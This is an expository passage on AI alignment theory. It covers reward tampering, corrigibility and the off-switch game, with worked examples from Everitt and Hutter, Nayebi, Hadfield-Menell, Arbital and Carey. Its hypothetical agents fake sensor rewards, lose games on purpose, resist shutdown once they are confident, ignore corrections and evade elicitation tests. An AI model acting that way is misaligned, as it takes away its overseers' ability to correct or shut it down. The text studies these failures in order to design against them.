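This is how probable *r* would be if the sensor were honest. An action is consistency-preserving if B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*) for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter let the agent choose only among actions that meet this condition.

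The designer can therefore compare two probabilities instead of listing forbidden acts. This is easier than foreseeing every movement that might disturb a robot's sensor, or working out from a neural network whether the agent believes it has tampered with anything. If an action fixes the sensor at 1, for example, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it a much lower probability unless nearly every candidate values the state at 1.

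When the agent sees a reward, it updates as if the sensor were honest. Let C(*r* | *s*, *u*) be 1 if *u*(*s*) = *r* and 0 otherwise. The expected posterior for *u* is then

Σ B(*r* | *s*) C(*u* | *s*, *r*) = Σ B(*r* | *s*) C(*u*) C(*r* | *s*, *u*) / C(*r* | *s*) = C(*u*), with the sums running over *r*.

In the last step, the condition makes B and C cancel, and C(*r* | *s*, *u*) sums to 1 over all rewards. No permitted action can shift the expected probability of a goal, so the agent satisfies Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics.

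The agent scores an action by the goals it will believe in afterwards:

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) B(*r* | *s*) C(*u* | *s*, *r*) *u*(*s*), with the sum running over *s*, *r* and *u*.

For a permitted action, the previous result replaces everything that involves *r* with the prior, which leaves

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) C(*u*) *u*(*s*).

Under the restriction, the reward no longer appears in V(*a*), so the agent gains nothing by faking it and can only look for states that its current mixture of utility functions values highly. Without the restriction, the agent would gain by faking the reward, because every utility function that remains after an observation satisfies *u*(*s*) = *r*. The agent's average value for the state would then be *r*, and V(*a*) would be the expected reward.

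Over several steps, an agent that maximized the shorter formula directly would have a different mixture at each step and would try to stop its later selves from learning, as in the naive version of cake or death. Everitt and Hutter's agent still scores actions by its later beliefs, so it does not have this reason to avoid learning.

### Losing on purpose

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose. Two utility functions both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to losing and the second assigns 1. The first is correct, and the program gives it a probability of 2/3.

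An unrestricted program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only the second utility function assigns a value of 1 to a lost game, so its posterior becomes 1 and the program values its loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 regardless of how the program sets its sensor. The program has moved its beliefs to the less probable goal because that goal is easier to satisfy.

A restricted program can't do this, because B assigns a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor has a value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

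Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea on a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of 5 situations with one of 4 sensor modes: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were 10 utility functions and 7 possible rewards, from −3 to 3. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent first had to work out C from B, using states in which the designer knew the sensor was honest. Two well-chosen states were enough. Under most settings, only actions that left the sensor honest passed the test.

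This is a small test, since the agent could move to any state and its hypothesis space included the true hypothesis. Still, it shows that an agent can apply the condition without being told which sensor settings count as tampering.

### What the condition lets through

Everitt and Hutter write that two kinds of tampering also pass in the chess example: a sensor that swaps −1 and 1, and one that always reports 0. Their claim appears to be wrong for a lost game at odds of 2/3 and 1/3.

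| Sensor after a loss | Chance of −1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Passes at 2/3 and 1/3 | Passes at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | yes | yes |
| Inverted | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | no | yes |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

The chances in the table are for the 2/3 and 1/3 prior. The mistake doesn't affect the example's conclusion, because the condition rules out more tampering than Everitt and Hutter say, and the program still avoids losing. They themselves report that the toy model usually excluded inverted sensors.

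An inverted sensor does pass at even odds, though, because −1 and 1 each have probability 1/2 whether or not the program swaps them. If the program then loses and the true value is −1, the sensor reports 1, and the program becomes certain of the wrong utility function. Like the agent that inverted its reward before a coin toss, the program keeps the expected probability of each goal the same but reverses what it learns.

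Suppose the program then plays a second game using what it has learned. It expects to average 0.5 with either sensor, because half the time it will believe that losing is worth 1. It does average 0.5 with an accurate sensor, but with an inverted one it loses when it should not and avoids losing when it should, for an average of −0.5.

Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent tampers only when it has a reason to, and their theorem shows that it has none. But the program has no reason to avoid the inverted sensor either, unless inverting it takes effort. They also expect the agent to prefer the original signal, because changing a signal can never make it more informative. An inverted signal is just as informative, though, and misleads the program only because the program interprets it as if it were the original.

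The test also checks only the rewards the agent might see next. In a neutral position, both utility functions give 0 and an inverted sensor reports 0, so the program may invert its sensor there whatever the odds. Everitt and Hutter cover a single action followed by a single reward, so the inverted sensor never causes harm in their setting. In a longer game, the program could take the inverted sensor into positions where the utility functions disagree. Everitt and Hutter list the extension to many steps as an open problem.

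Another open problem is how to treat small errors, since a trained agent's B and C will seldom match exactly. Suppose a designer tolerates a difference of up to 0.1 in the probability of any reward. The program with the 2/3 prior could then lose while using a sensor that sometimes turns −1 into 1, raising the chance of a 1 from 0.33 to 0.43. It would value the loss at about −0.13 (0.43 − 0.57) instead of −0.33. If the designer tolerated a difference of more than 1/6, the program would lose on purpose.

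The choice of candidate utility functions also matters. If one candidate values whatever the sensor reports, it always agrees with the observed reward, so no evidence can count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest including only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor. Any mixture of such functions also ignores the sensor, so this guarantee holds whatever evidence the agent chooses, for the same reason that a unanimous ranking does.

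None of this makes the agent look for evidence. The chess program learns nothing in the neutral position because both utility functions give the same reward there. It can stay in such positions indefinitely without breaking the rule.

### Using diagrams to find incentives

Another approach, based on causal influence diagrams, is to remove the agent's reason to tamper. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define a control incentive for problems with one decision. An optimal agent has a control incentive on a variable if setting that variable to the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected payoff. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff.

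Suppose a lecturer wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have a control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on it.

Some variables affect an agent's payoff only through the agent's own later actions. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes Mr Jones, who wants green grass. He might want to control the weather, because it affects the grass directly, and he might also want to control the weather forecast, but only to make it more accurate. Everitt and colleagues apply this principle to the evidence from which an agent learns its goal. If that evidence affects the payoff only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

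They compare several designs in the simulated world of rocks and diamonds. Two settings determine whether rocks and diamonds in the goal area are worth 1 or −1. The correct values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the settings start reversed. The agent flips a setting by stepping on it, and visiting the user sets both correctly.

| Design | How the agent scores the future | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
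| Ordinary | By whatever reward function is in place at each step | Set both values to 1 and collect everything |
| Current reward, planning for changes | By its present reward function, knowing that a changed one would guide its later actions | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | By its present reward function, as if that would guide all its later actions | Walk past the user, accept the correction and collect diamonds |
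| Direct learning | By the intended reward function, which it is unsure of | Visit the user first, then collect diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the reward function it would have had under a fixed safe policy | Predict the correction and collect diamonds |

### Optimizing the current reward function

The agent that walked around its user is an example of the second design. In the third design, the agent uses the same reward function but plans as if nothing would ever replace it. In that plan, a correction has no effect on the agent's later actions, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent one. After each real correction, it makes a new plan with the new reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of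 the world.

The first assumption can fail if others can inspect the agent, because the agent might then change its reward function to convince a partner that it will cooperate. Stating the assumptions explicitly lets a designer check for cases like this.

Because the agent is indifferent, it also won't seek correction. In the simulated world, it meets the user only because the user stands on the shortest route to the rocks. If the user stood a few squares off that route, the agent would have no reason to take the detour and would keep collecting rocks. This design protects a person's ability to correct the agent, but the person may have to approach the agent to do so.

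The training algorithm may determine which of the two current-reward designs a developer ends up with. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes to their reward function, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, may naturally produce agents that plan for them. One advantage of an agent that plans for these changes is that it protects its reward function from accidents.

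*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that removes more of the agent's incentives by scoring each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which can take distant effects into account. The action still affects these two scores through the next state, so the agent has a control incentive on them. It has none on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent may have one on all of them.

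An agent trained this way gains nothing by arranging what it will see later, but it also gains nothing by collecting evidence for later use. Reading the shopping list has no immediate payoff, so the household robot would read it only if the overseer approved. The overseer then chooses the evidence and has to know which evidence is worth having.

### Learning the intended reward directly

A direct learning agent tries to maximize the intended reward function itself and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. In the diagram, arrows run from the intended reward function to the payoffs and to the user's data. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to the intended reward function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The agent can still affect the data, however, and Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to limit its reasons for doing so:

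- The data affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if a user who answers "diamonds" then goes to help collect them, because the agent may want that answer for the sake of the help.
- The intended reward function doesn't affect how the world changes. This fails if a user who wants diamonds has already marked where they are, because the user's answers then also contain information about the map.
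- The payoff doesn't depend on the data itself. This fails if the reward includes how pleased the user sounds, which gives the agent a reason to seek pleased answers.

Under these assumptions, the data affects the payoff only through the agent's own actions, and it is informative only about the intended reward function. The agent's only reason to influence the data is therefore to make it more informative about what the user wants. In the simulated world, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible and ignores a source it knows is unreliable.

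A unanimous ranking is safe with such an agent, because the agent can't affect which reward function is right. But seeking informative data can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In a milder case, the household robot has found plant food on the shopping list and could settle the question by reading its owner's diary. Asking the owner subtracts 2, so the robot will read the diary instead if its reward functions subtract less than 2 for that. The designer has to include the owner's dislike of snooping in every reward function in the space, because the learning design doesn't account for it.

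The agent also depends on the designer's account of how the user's data relates to the intended reward. One common account is that people usually choose what serves their goals and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving the likelihoods from this account when the data consists of a user's actions. But it doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with, because a corrupted message needn't look like anyone's attempt to reach a goal.

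A wrong likelihood can make the agent ignore a real correction. Suppose the agent gives "rocks" a probability of 0.9, and its designer has specified that the user is right 60% of the time. When the user says "diamonds", the agent's probability for diamonds rises only from 0.1 to 0.14, and the agent keeps collecting rocks. If the designer had specified 99%, the probability would have risen to 0.92. Ryan Carey has described similar failures caused by misspecified priors.

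As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with the third design, so that the agent plans as if nobody would ever replace its learning process. It then has no reason to resist a replacement. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that outputs whatever reward function the user has set.

### The reward function that would have been learned

A designer can define an agent's goal as what the agent would have learned if it had behaved differently, instead of specifying how data relates to a hidden goal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a concert robot that hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to people wearing them.

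Half of those attending are adults, and each person's appearance matches their true age group with probability 2/3. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID, which subtracts 1 from its reward. A human then has a 1% chance of checking the person. If the robot was wrong, the human corrects the wristband and the robot loses 1. Serving a drink is worth 1 if the person has a wristband and −1 if not.

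The designer wants the robot to judge by appearance or check IDs, but the robot gives everyone a wristband. That is worth about 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. The wristband was supposed to be evidence of age, but the robot hands it out to make drinks count.

To fix this, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace "the person has a wristband" with "the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs". Let X be the original event, Y the replacement, π₀ the policy of always checking, and *s* the initial state, which includes the person's age. Then

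P(Y | *h*) = Σ P(*s* | *h*) P(X | *s*, π₀), with the sum running over initial states *s*.

This has the same form as the definition of an uninfluenceable process, with the initial state in place of the environment. The event Y is therefore unriggable, so the robot can't make a child count as an adult by handing out a wristband.

The robot only has to predict what would have happened under π₀, without ever following it. π₀ would be a poor policy to follow here, with an expected reward of −1. The new reward makes the robot give wristbands and drinks to exactly those it believes are adults.

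The construction removes the robot's reason to corrupt the evidence but doesn't give it enough reason to collect more by checking people's ages. A person who looks like an adult has a 2/3 chance of being one, so serving them without checking has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Checking first would raise this to 2/3 but would also subtract 1, leaving −1/3. The robot therefore judges by appearance, and about a third of the people it serves are under age.

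Everitt and colleagues apply the same method to whole reward functions. In the simulated world, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Unlike the direct learner, it can learn the relation it needs from data, because it can observe corrections. This requires the user to respond in the same stable way in the real and imagined cases. Like the direct learner, the agent may cause harm to get information, in this case about what would have happened.

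The method has a serious drawback if people want to control the agent as it works. Suppose the safe policy for a cleaning robot is to wait beside its owner. Instead, the robot cleans the floor and scratches it, and the owner tells it to stop. If it had waited, there would have been no scratches and no such instruction, so the robot may ignore the instruction. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method isn't useful when people need actual control.

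They propose another method for this, in which the designer chooses unriggable stand-ins for the event and its opposite. Each stand-in must be no more probable than the lowest probability the agent could give to what it stands for. At the concert, the stand-ins depend on the 1% of cases that a human checks, which the robot cannot influence. Once the real event is certain, the stand-in for its opposite has probability zero, and only the reward for the real event remains. The agent then follows a real instruction once it is settled but gains nothing by influencing it beforehand. However, the designer has to find suitable stand-ins, and the rewards must be statistically independent of them.

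### Ranking deference first

The household robot stopped asking once it was sure enough of the answer, and an agent that learns honestly can do the same. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference independent of what the agent learns. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, whose weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the list:

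- Deference is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down without waiting.
- Switch access falls below 0 if the assistant's estimate of whether the off switch works changes.
- Truthfulness is 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- Caution falls below 0 if the assistant's estimates of other protected quantities change.
- Task value is between −B and B.

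The weights must be far enough apart that a lower-priority score can't outweigh a higher-priority one. An agent that acts without approval loses 2α₁ and could gain at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in caution and 2Bα₅ in task value, so Nayebi requires 2α₁ to exceed the sum of these gains. Similar conditions protect truthfulness and caution.

For the household robot, B is 20. The weights 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet all the conditions, as long as the mildest impact the designer wants to prevent has a caution score of −1. If the robot is certain that the owner wants the kitchen cleaned, and the other three scores are the same either way, asking first is worth 83 + 8 = 91 and cleaning at once is worth −83 + 10 = −73. The robot therefore keeps asking, whereas the original robot stopped asking at a probability of 0.8.

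Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy always waits, preserves the switch and tells the truth, and only then pursues the task. This holds whatever the assistant and the human each know, even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. This guarantee doesn't by itself make the assistant useful, and Nayebi shows that a corrigible policy can do harm on average. To prove a benefit, he assumes that the human stops the assistant whenever stopping has the higher expected value, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

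If the assistant has to learn the five scores, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the error, where the error is the loss from imperfect planning plus four times the largest mistake in the total score. With the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so the bound guarantees a chance below 1% only if the error is below about 0.0043, on a total score that runs from −229 to 145.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it doesn't cover an agent that plans far ahead. It uses a discount factor γ, the weight of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, a sum that limits how far the total score can be from zero. The margin for caution is less than α₄, and the sum is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all above α₄. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less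 than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. An assistant that meets this condition gives a reward two rounds away less than 1/81 of the weight it would have now.

The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is even narrower. It requires the expected task value to be at least B after every safe history, and B is also the most a task can be worth. Even then, the bound guarantees a benefit only if there is no error.

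Nayebi's ranking places some limits on how the assistant gathers information. In the version with many rounds, reading a shopping list counts as an action, so the assistant must ask first. But the assistant still chooses what to propose. It can also leave things out under the truthfulness score, as Milgrom's salesman can.

The caution score can even discourage learning, because Nayebi's formula compares the assistant's estimates before and after the human replies. Suppose the power supply is the only protected quantity, and the assistant thinks it is intact with probability 0.9. The human can see the power supply and approves a certain proposal if and only if it is intact. Approval raises the assistant's estimate by 0.1, and refusal lowers it by 0.9. The average penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the assistant has done nothing to the power supply. The changes average zero,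 as conservation of expected evidence requires, but the penalty counts only their size.

A proposal that would get the same reply either way incurs no such penalty. Since caution takes priority over the task, the assistant has a reason to prefer proposals whose answers give it no information about the power supply. By Nayebi's theorem, the best policy never incurs this penalty, so the human's replies must leave those estimates unchanged.

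A workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, compares the new estimates with what the assistant would expect if it did nothing. This comparison no longer counts changes that would have happened anyway, but it still counts the human's reply. This version also suggests penalizing the assistant for changing its own values or getting a human to change them. The penalty discourages rigging, but it could also apply to an assistant that prompts a needed correction by asking someone to check its values.

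### Reading the beliefs of a trained agent

Everitt and Hutter's condition and Nayebi's caution score both require access to the agent's beliefs. Designers can look up those beliefs if they wrote them down as explicit probabilities. A trained neural network may have no table of probabilities to consult, and an obvious alternative is to train it to answer questions about what it believes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show why this might not work. One example is a program that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements but have no record of whether the sun was shining. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

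There is a proof that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. While the evaluators are always right, an agent that gives whatever answer they would accept gives the same answers as an honest agent and gets the same rewards. Their answers differ only when the evaluators are wrong, which by assumption never happens in training.

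An agent of the second kind could defeat Everitt and Hutter's test. If evaluators asked it for the probability that its sensor will report 1, it would give the figure they expected from a sensor that worked properly, even if it had tampered with the sensor. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces such an agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings instead of its answers.

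## Does deference outlast the agent's own inquiries?

Nayebi's assistant defers because its designer ranks deference above every other goal. Under a simpler idea, the designer doesn't need to add deference, because an agent that is unsure what a person wants will choose to defer anyway. But this deference lasts only as long as the uncertainty, and the household robot lost some of its uncertainty just by reading a shopping list. The off-switch game shows how uncertain an agent must be to defer, and what happens when it can reduce that uncertainty without asking the person.

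### The game and its proof

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a robot three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human and has some value U for her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U and tries to do whatever is best for her.

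Suppose the human is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so waiting is at least as good as either for every value of U, and therefore on average.

Let G be the average of U when every negative value counts as 0, and let L be the average size of the loss when every positive value counts as 0. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L. This advantage is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

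Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and considers every value of the booking between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. The value is positive with probability 0.6 and then averages 30, so G is 18. It is negative with probability 0.4 and then averages −20, so L is 8. Proposing the hotel and waiting is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

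A robot gains less from waiting when it is more confident that the booking is good. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The proof works only if the human's answer depends on U. If she let the robot go ahead with a fixed probability *p* regardless of the action's worth, waiting would be worth *p*(G − L), which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, the robot would have no more reason to preserve the switch than to let lightning strike it.

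### A human who sometimes errs

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows the human to make the wrong choice with some probability. If that probability is ε for good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Its advantage over the robot's best alternative is

min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

(The paper's main theorem has a misprint in the term for bad actions, giving the probability that the human is right instead of the probability that she is wrong. The proof has the correct version.)

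If Alice errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4. The robot still prefers this to booking at once, and would as long as she erred less than 8/26 (about 31%) of the time. But a robot that is certain of U gains nothing from her answer. Either G or L is then zero, so the first term of the formula is zero and any chance of error makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

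They also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that she allows the action. The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π′ is the rate at which π rises with U, and a correction is any answer that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what corrections would cost if they came at random. The first is what the robot gains because they don't, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

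A designer might try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In calculations, this makes the robot defer more but also makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot is most useful to its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### When the robot can find out for itself

In the game, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather information from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

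Suppose the hotel robot can read Alice's old travel reviews, which reveal for certain whether she would be happy with the booking. Reading them takes no time or effort.

| The robot's plan | Value if Alice never errs | Value if Alice errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 10 |
| Propose and wait | 18 | 15.4 |
| Read the reviews, then propose and wait anyway | 18 | 15.4 |
| Read the reviews, then book or drop the idea | 18 | 18 |

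Before it reads the reviews, the robot defers to Alice, because waiting for her decision is worth 15.4 and booking immediately is worth only 10. After reading them, it no longer defers. If the reviews are favourable, booking is worth 30 and waiting is worth 27. If they are unfavourable, dropping the idea is worth 0 and waiting is worth −2, because Alice might approve the hotel by mistake. The robot can therefore foresee that reading the reviews will end its deference, whatever they contain.

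Conservation of expected evidence does not prevent this. The robot's expected probability that Alice would be glad of the hotel stays at 0.6, but its deference depends on how evenly its beliefs are divided between gain and loss. G and L are averages under the robot's beliefs, so their expected values after any evidence equal their present values. After each possible result, min(G, L) is at most G and at most L, so its expected value can't exceed the smaller of their present values. The other term, ε(G + L), doesn't change on average. Private evidence therefore never raises the robot's expected incentive to defer, provided it doesn't change how often the human errs.

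A particular piece of evidence can still make the robot more inclined to ask, as a bad review might if the robot had been confident. But even inconclusive evidence can end deference. Suppose the reviews are right only 85% of the time, less often than Alice is, and that their errors are independent of hers. The robot then books without asking if the reviews are favourable, and still asks if they are unfavourable. This plan is worth 15.85, slightly more than always asking. Because the robot already leaned towards booking, it stops asking after favourable reviews whenever they are more than 80% reliable.

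If the reviews are as conclusive as the robot believes, Alice gains 2.6 on average from a robot that no longer defers to her. But if the robot treats the reviews as conclusive when they are right with probability *q*, its plan is worth 18*q* − 8(1 − *q*), which is less than the 15.4 it would get by asking her whenever *q* is below 0.9. If the reviews are right 70% of the time, for example, the plan is worth only 10.2.

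### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised the same problem for much more capable machines, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains it with three utility functions. An AI gives each function a 1/3 probability of being the right one, and no single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI believes that humans know which function is right and would achieve a fairly good outcome by that function without the AI. When it begins to optimize the first function, its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The AI infers that the first function is wrong and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each.

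Suppose the AI can achieve 10 under the function it chooses to optimize, but 0 under the others. A compromise between the second and third functions is worth 5.5 under both, and humans would achieve 6 under the right function.

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continues with the first function | 0 |
| Switches to the second | 5 |
| Switches to the third | 5 |
| Compromises between the second and third | 5.5 |
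| Shuts down and leaves the matter to humans | 6 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which function is right, then optimizes it | 10, minus the cost of learning |

With only the first five options, the AI shuts down because humans know what to aim for, even though it is better than they are at optimizing anything it chooses. Even this result requires that compromises between the functions work badly. If the second function counted paperclips and the third counted staples, for example, a world filled half with paperclips and half with staples would probably score higher than anything humans would do.

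The sixth option lets the AI learn what the humans know, which removes its reason to defer to them and shut down. It will resist shutdown if learning reduces its payoff by less than 4. Even before it finishes learning, it has a reason to stay switched on if it can foresee that it will one day know enough to act alone.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn by observation which function is right would remove its reason to defer. It defers only because it thinks that what humans do depends on which function is right, so it can learn by watching them. If humans acted the same way whichever function was right, and their actions did well under all of the functions, the AI could probably find actions that did even better. If no observation could settle which function is right, Arbital argues, the AI would act on its mixture of the functions as a fixed goal.

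The same reasoning applies to attempts to correct how the AI learns. An AI that expects to do well by its present rule for interpreting evidence has a reason to resist a new rule that would lead it to a different goal. To defer permanently, it would have to believe that its conclusions will be worse than the humans' even after accounting for that belief. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in which Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design.

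### What the argument leaves open

Defenders of uncertain goals reply that the bad outcome follows from the example's assumptions. The AI gives zero probability to what humans actually want, so it could only learn the wrong thing. If one of the three functions were the true one, the AI would be right that it could serve people better than they could serve themselves, and its refusal to shut down would not harm them. On this view, the example shows that a bad prior is dangerous but is little evidence against making an AI uncertain about its goals.

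Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, thinks the argument is good but that its main lesson is about learning. Uncertainty does not make an AI correctable once it has taken all the evidence into account, so the designer still needs a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write one, since it would have to separate what people value from the mistakes they make. They want correctable machines so that they don't have to solve this problem first. Christiano allows that uncertainty could still be useful if machines remain far from having taken in all the evidence, or if the study of human thinking advances as fast as they do.

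Russell and Yudkowsky debated the point in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog post gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to consult people while it is uncertain about the colour, but once they tell it, it has no reason to listen to anything else they want. The proof that unanimous rankings survive any evidence applies to this ranking as much as to a good one, because every function in the AI's hypothesis space favours paperclips.

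Russell objects that no sensible designer would use a prior that rules out everything except paperclips. He adds that if the prior omits the true function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky replies that any rule anyone now knows how to state would end up far from human values. The AI also stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain, and it can plan for that moment in advance.

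Russell also argues that staying switched on to gather evidence is itself an action the AI could propose. If it isn't sure people would agree, it should ask them first, for the same reason it asks about anything else. This works if their answer would tell the AI something about its goal. But an AI that is already sure it should make paperclips can predict that people will refuse, and it will judge their refusal to be a mistake. This is the case in the off-switch game where a robot that is certain of its goal ignores an irrational human.

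According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men seem to disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. A 0.1% error would leave the AI just as unwilling to shut down as a large error would, though people would lose less.

### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can be enough. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach Shah defended.) In one scenario, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky route's actual value. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot believe the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. The robot does not account for the possibility that its code is faulty.

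The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human tells it, because both values it considers possible are above 1. It is still unsure how much the route is worth, but it is sure that it should take it, so it has no reason to defer. In 5% of all cases the route is really worth −50, so even with the best possible orders, the human's average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

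Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky route. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, nothing improves, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey, the human can order the safe route and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. The human then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

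That solution fails again if the robot can take a path around the switch. The designer could add a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robot would shut down too, and the human would get 0. Making shutdown exactly as rewarding as continuing is no more reliable, because the faulty robot allows shutdown if going around the switch slightly reduces its reward, but goes around if that increases its reward at all. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, and a learning system that has no incentive to remove it.

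Carey invented the sign error, so the scenario isn't evidence of how often real systems would fail this way. But it shows that the proof of deference depends on the robot's whole model being right, which is hard to guarantee in a system whose off switch exists for cases where something has gone wrong.

### Obedience and missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how obedience changes as a robot learns in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human gives an order in each round, and the robot either follows it or takes a different action. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders so far.

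If the robot's model is right, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it matches blind obedience in every round only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best available. The robot eventually gained more by disobeying a less rational human, but it took longer to learn from her.

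The results change when the robot has the wrong list of features. If the list includes features that don't matter to the human, the robot obeys more than it would with the right list and still ends up doing as well as possible. If the list leaves out features that do matter, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that follows every order. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

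The hotel example shows why omissions reduce obedience. Suppose the robot knows only the price of each hotel, and Alice orders a mid-priced one because it is near her meeting. If value is proportional to price, the best hotel is the cheapest when the weight on price is negative and the most expensive when it is positive. No weight makes the mid-priced one the best, so the robot treats every such order as a mistake.

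Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's list of features is incomplete. Some estimation methods should almost always lead a robot to follow a human's first order, because a single order is easy to explain. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten rounds in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order if it had seen no others. If it would have disobeyed too often, its list is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulation, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

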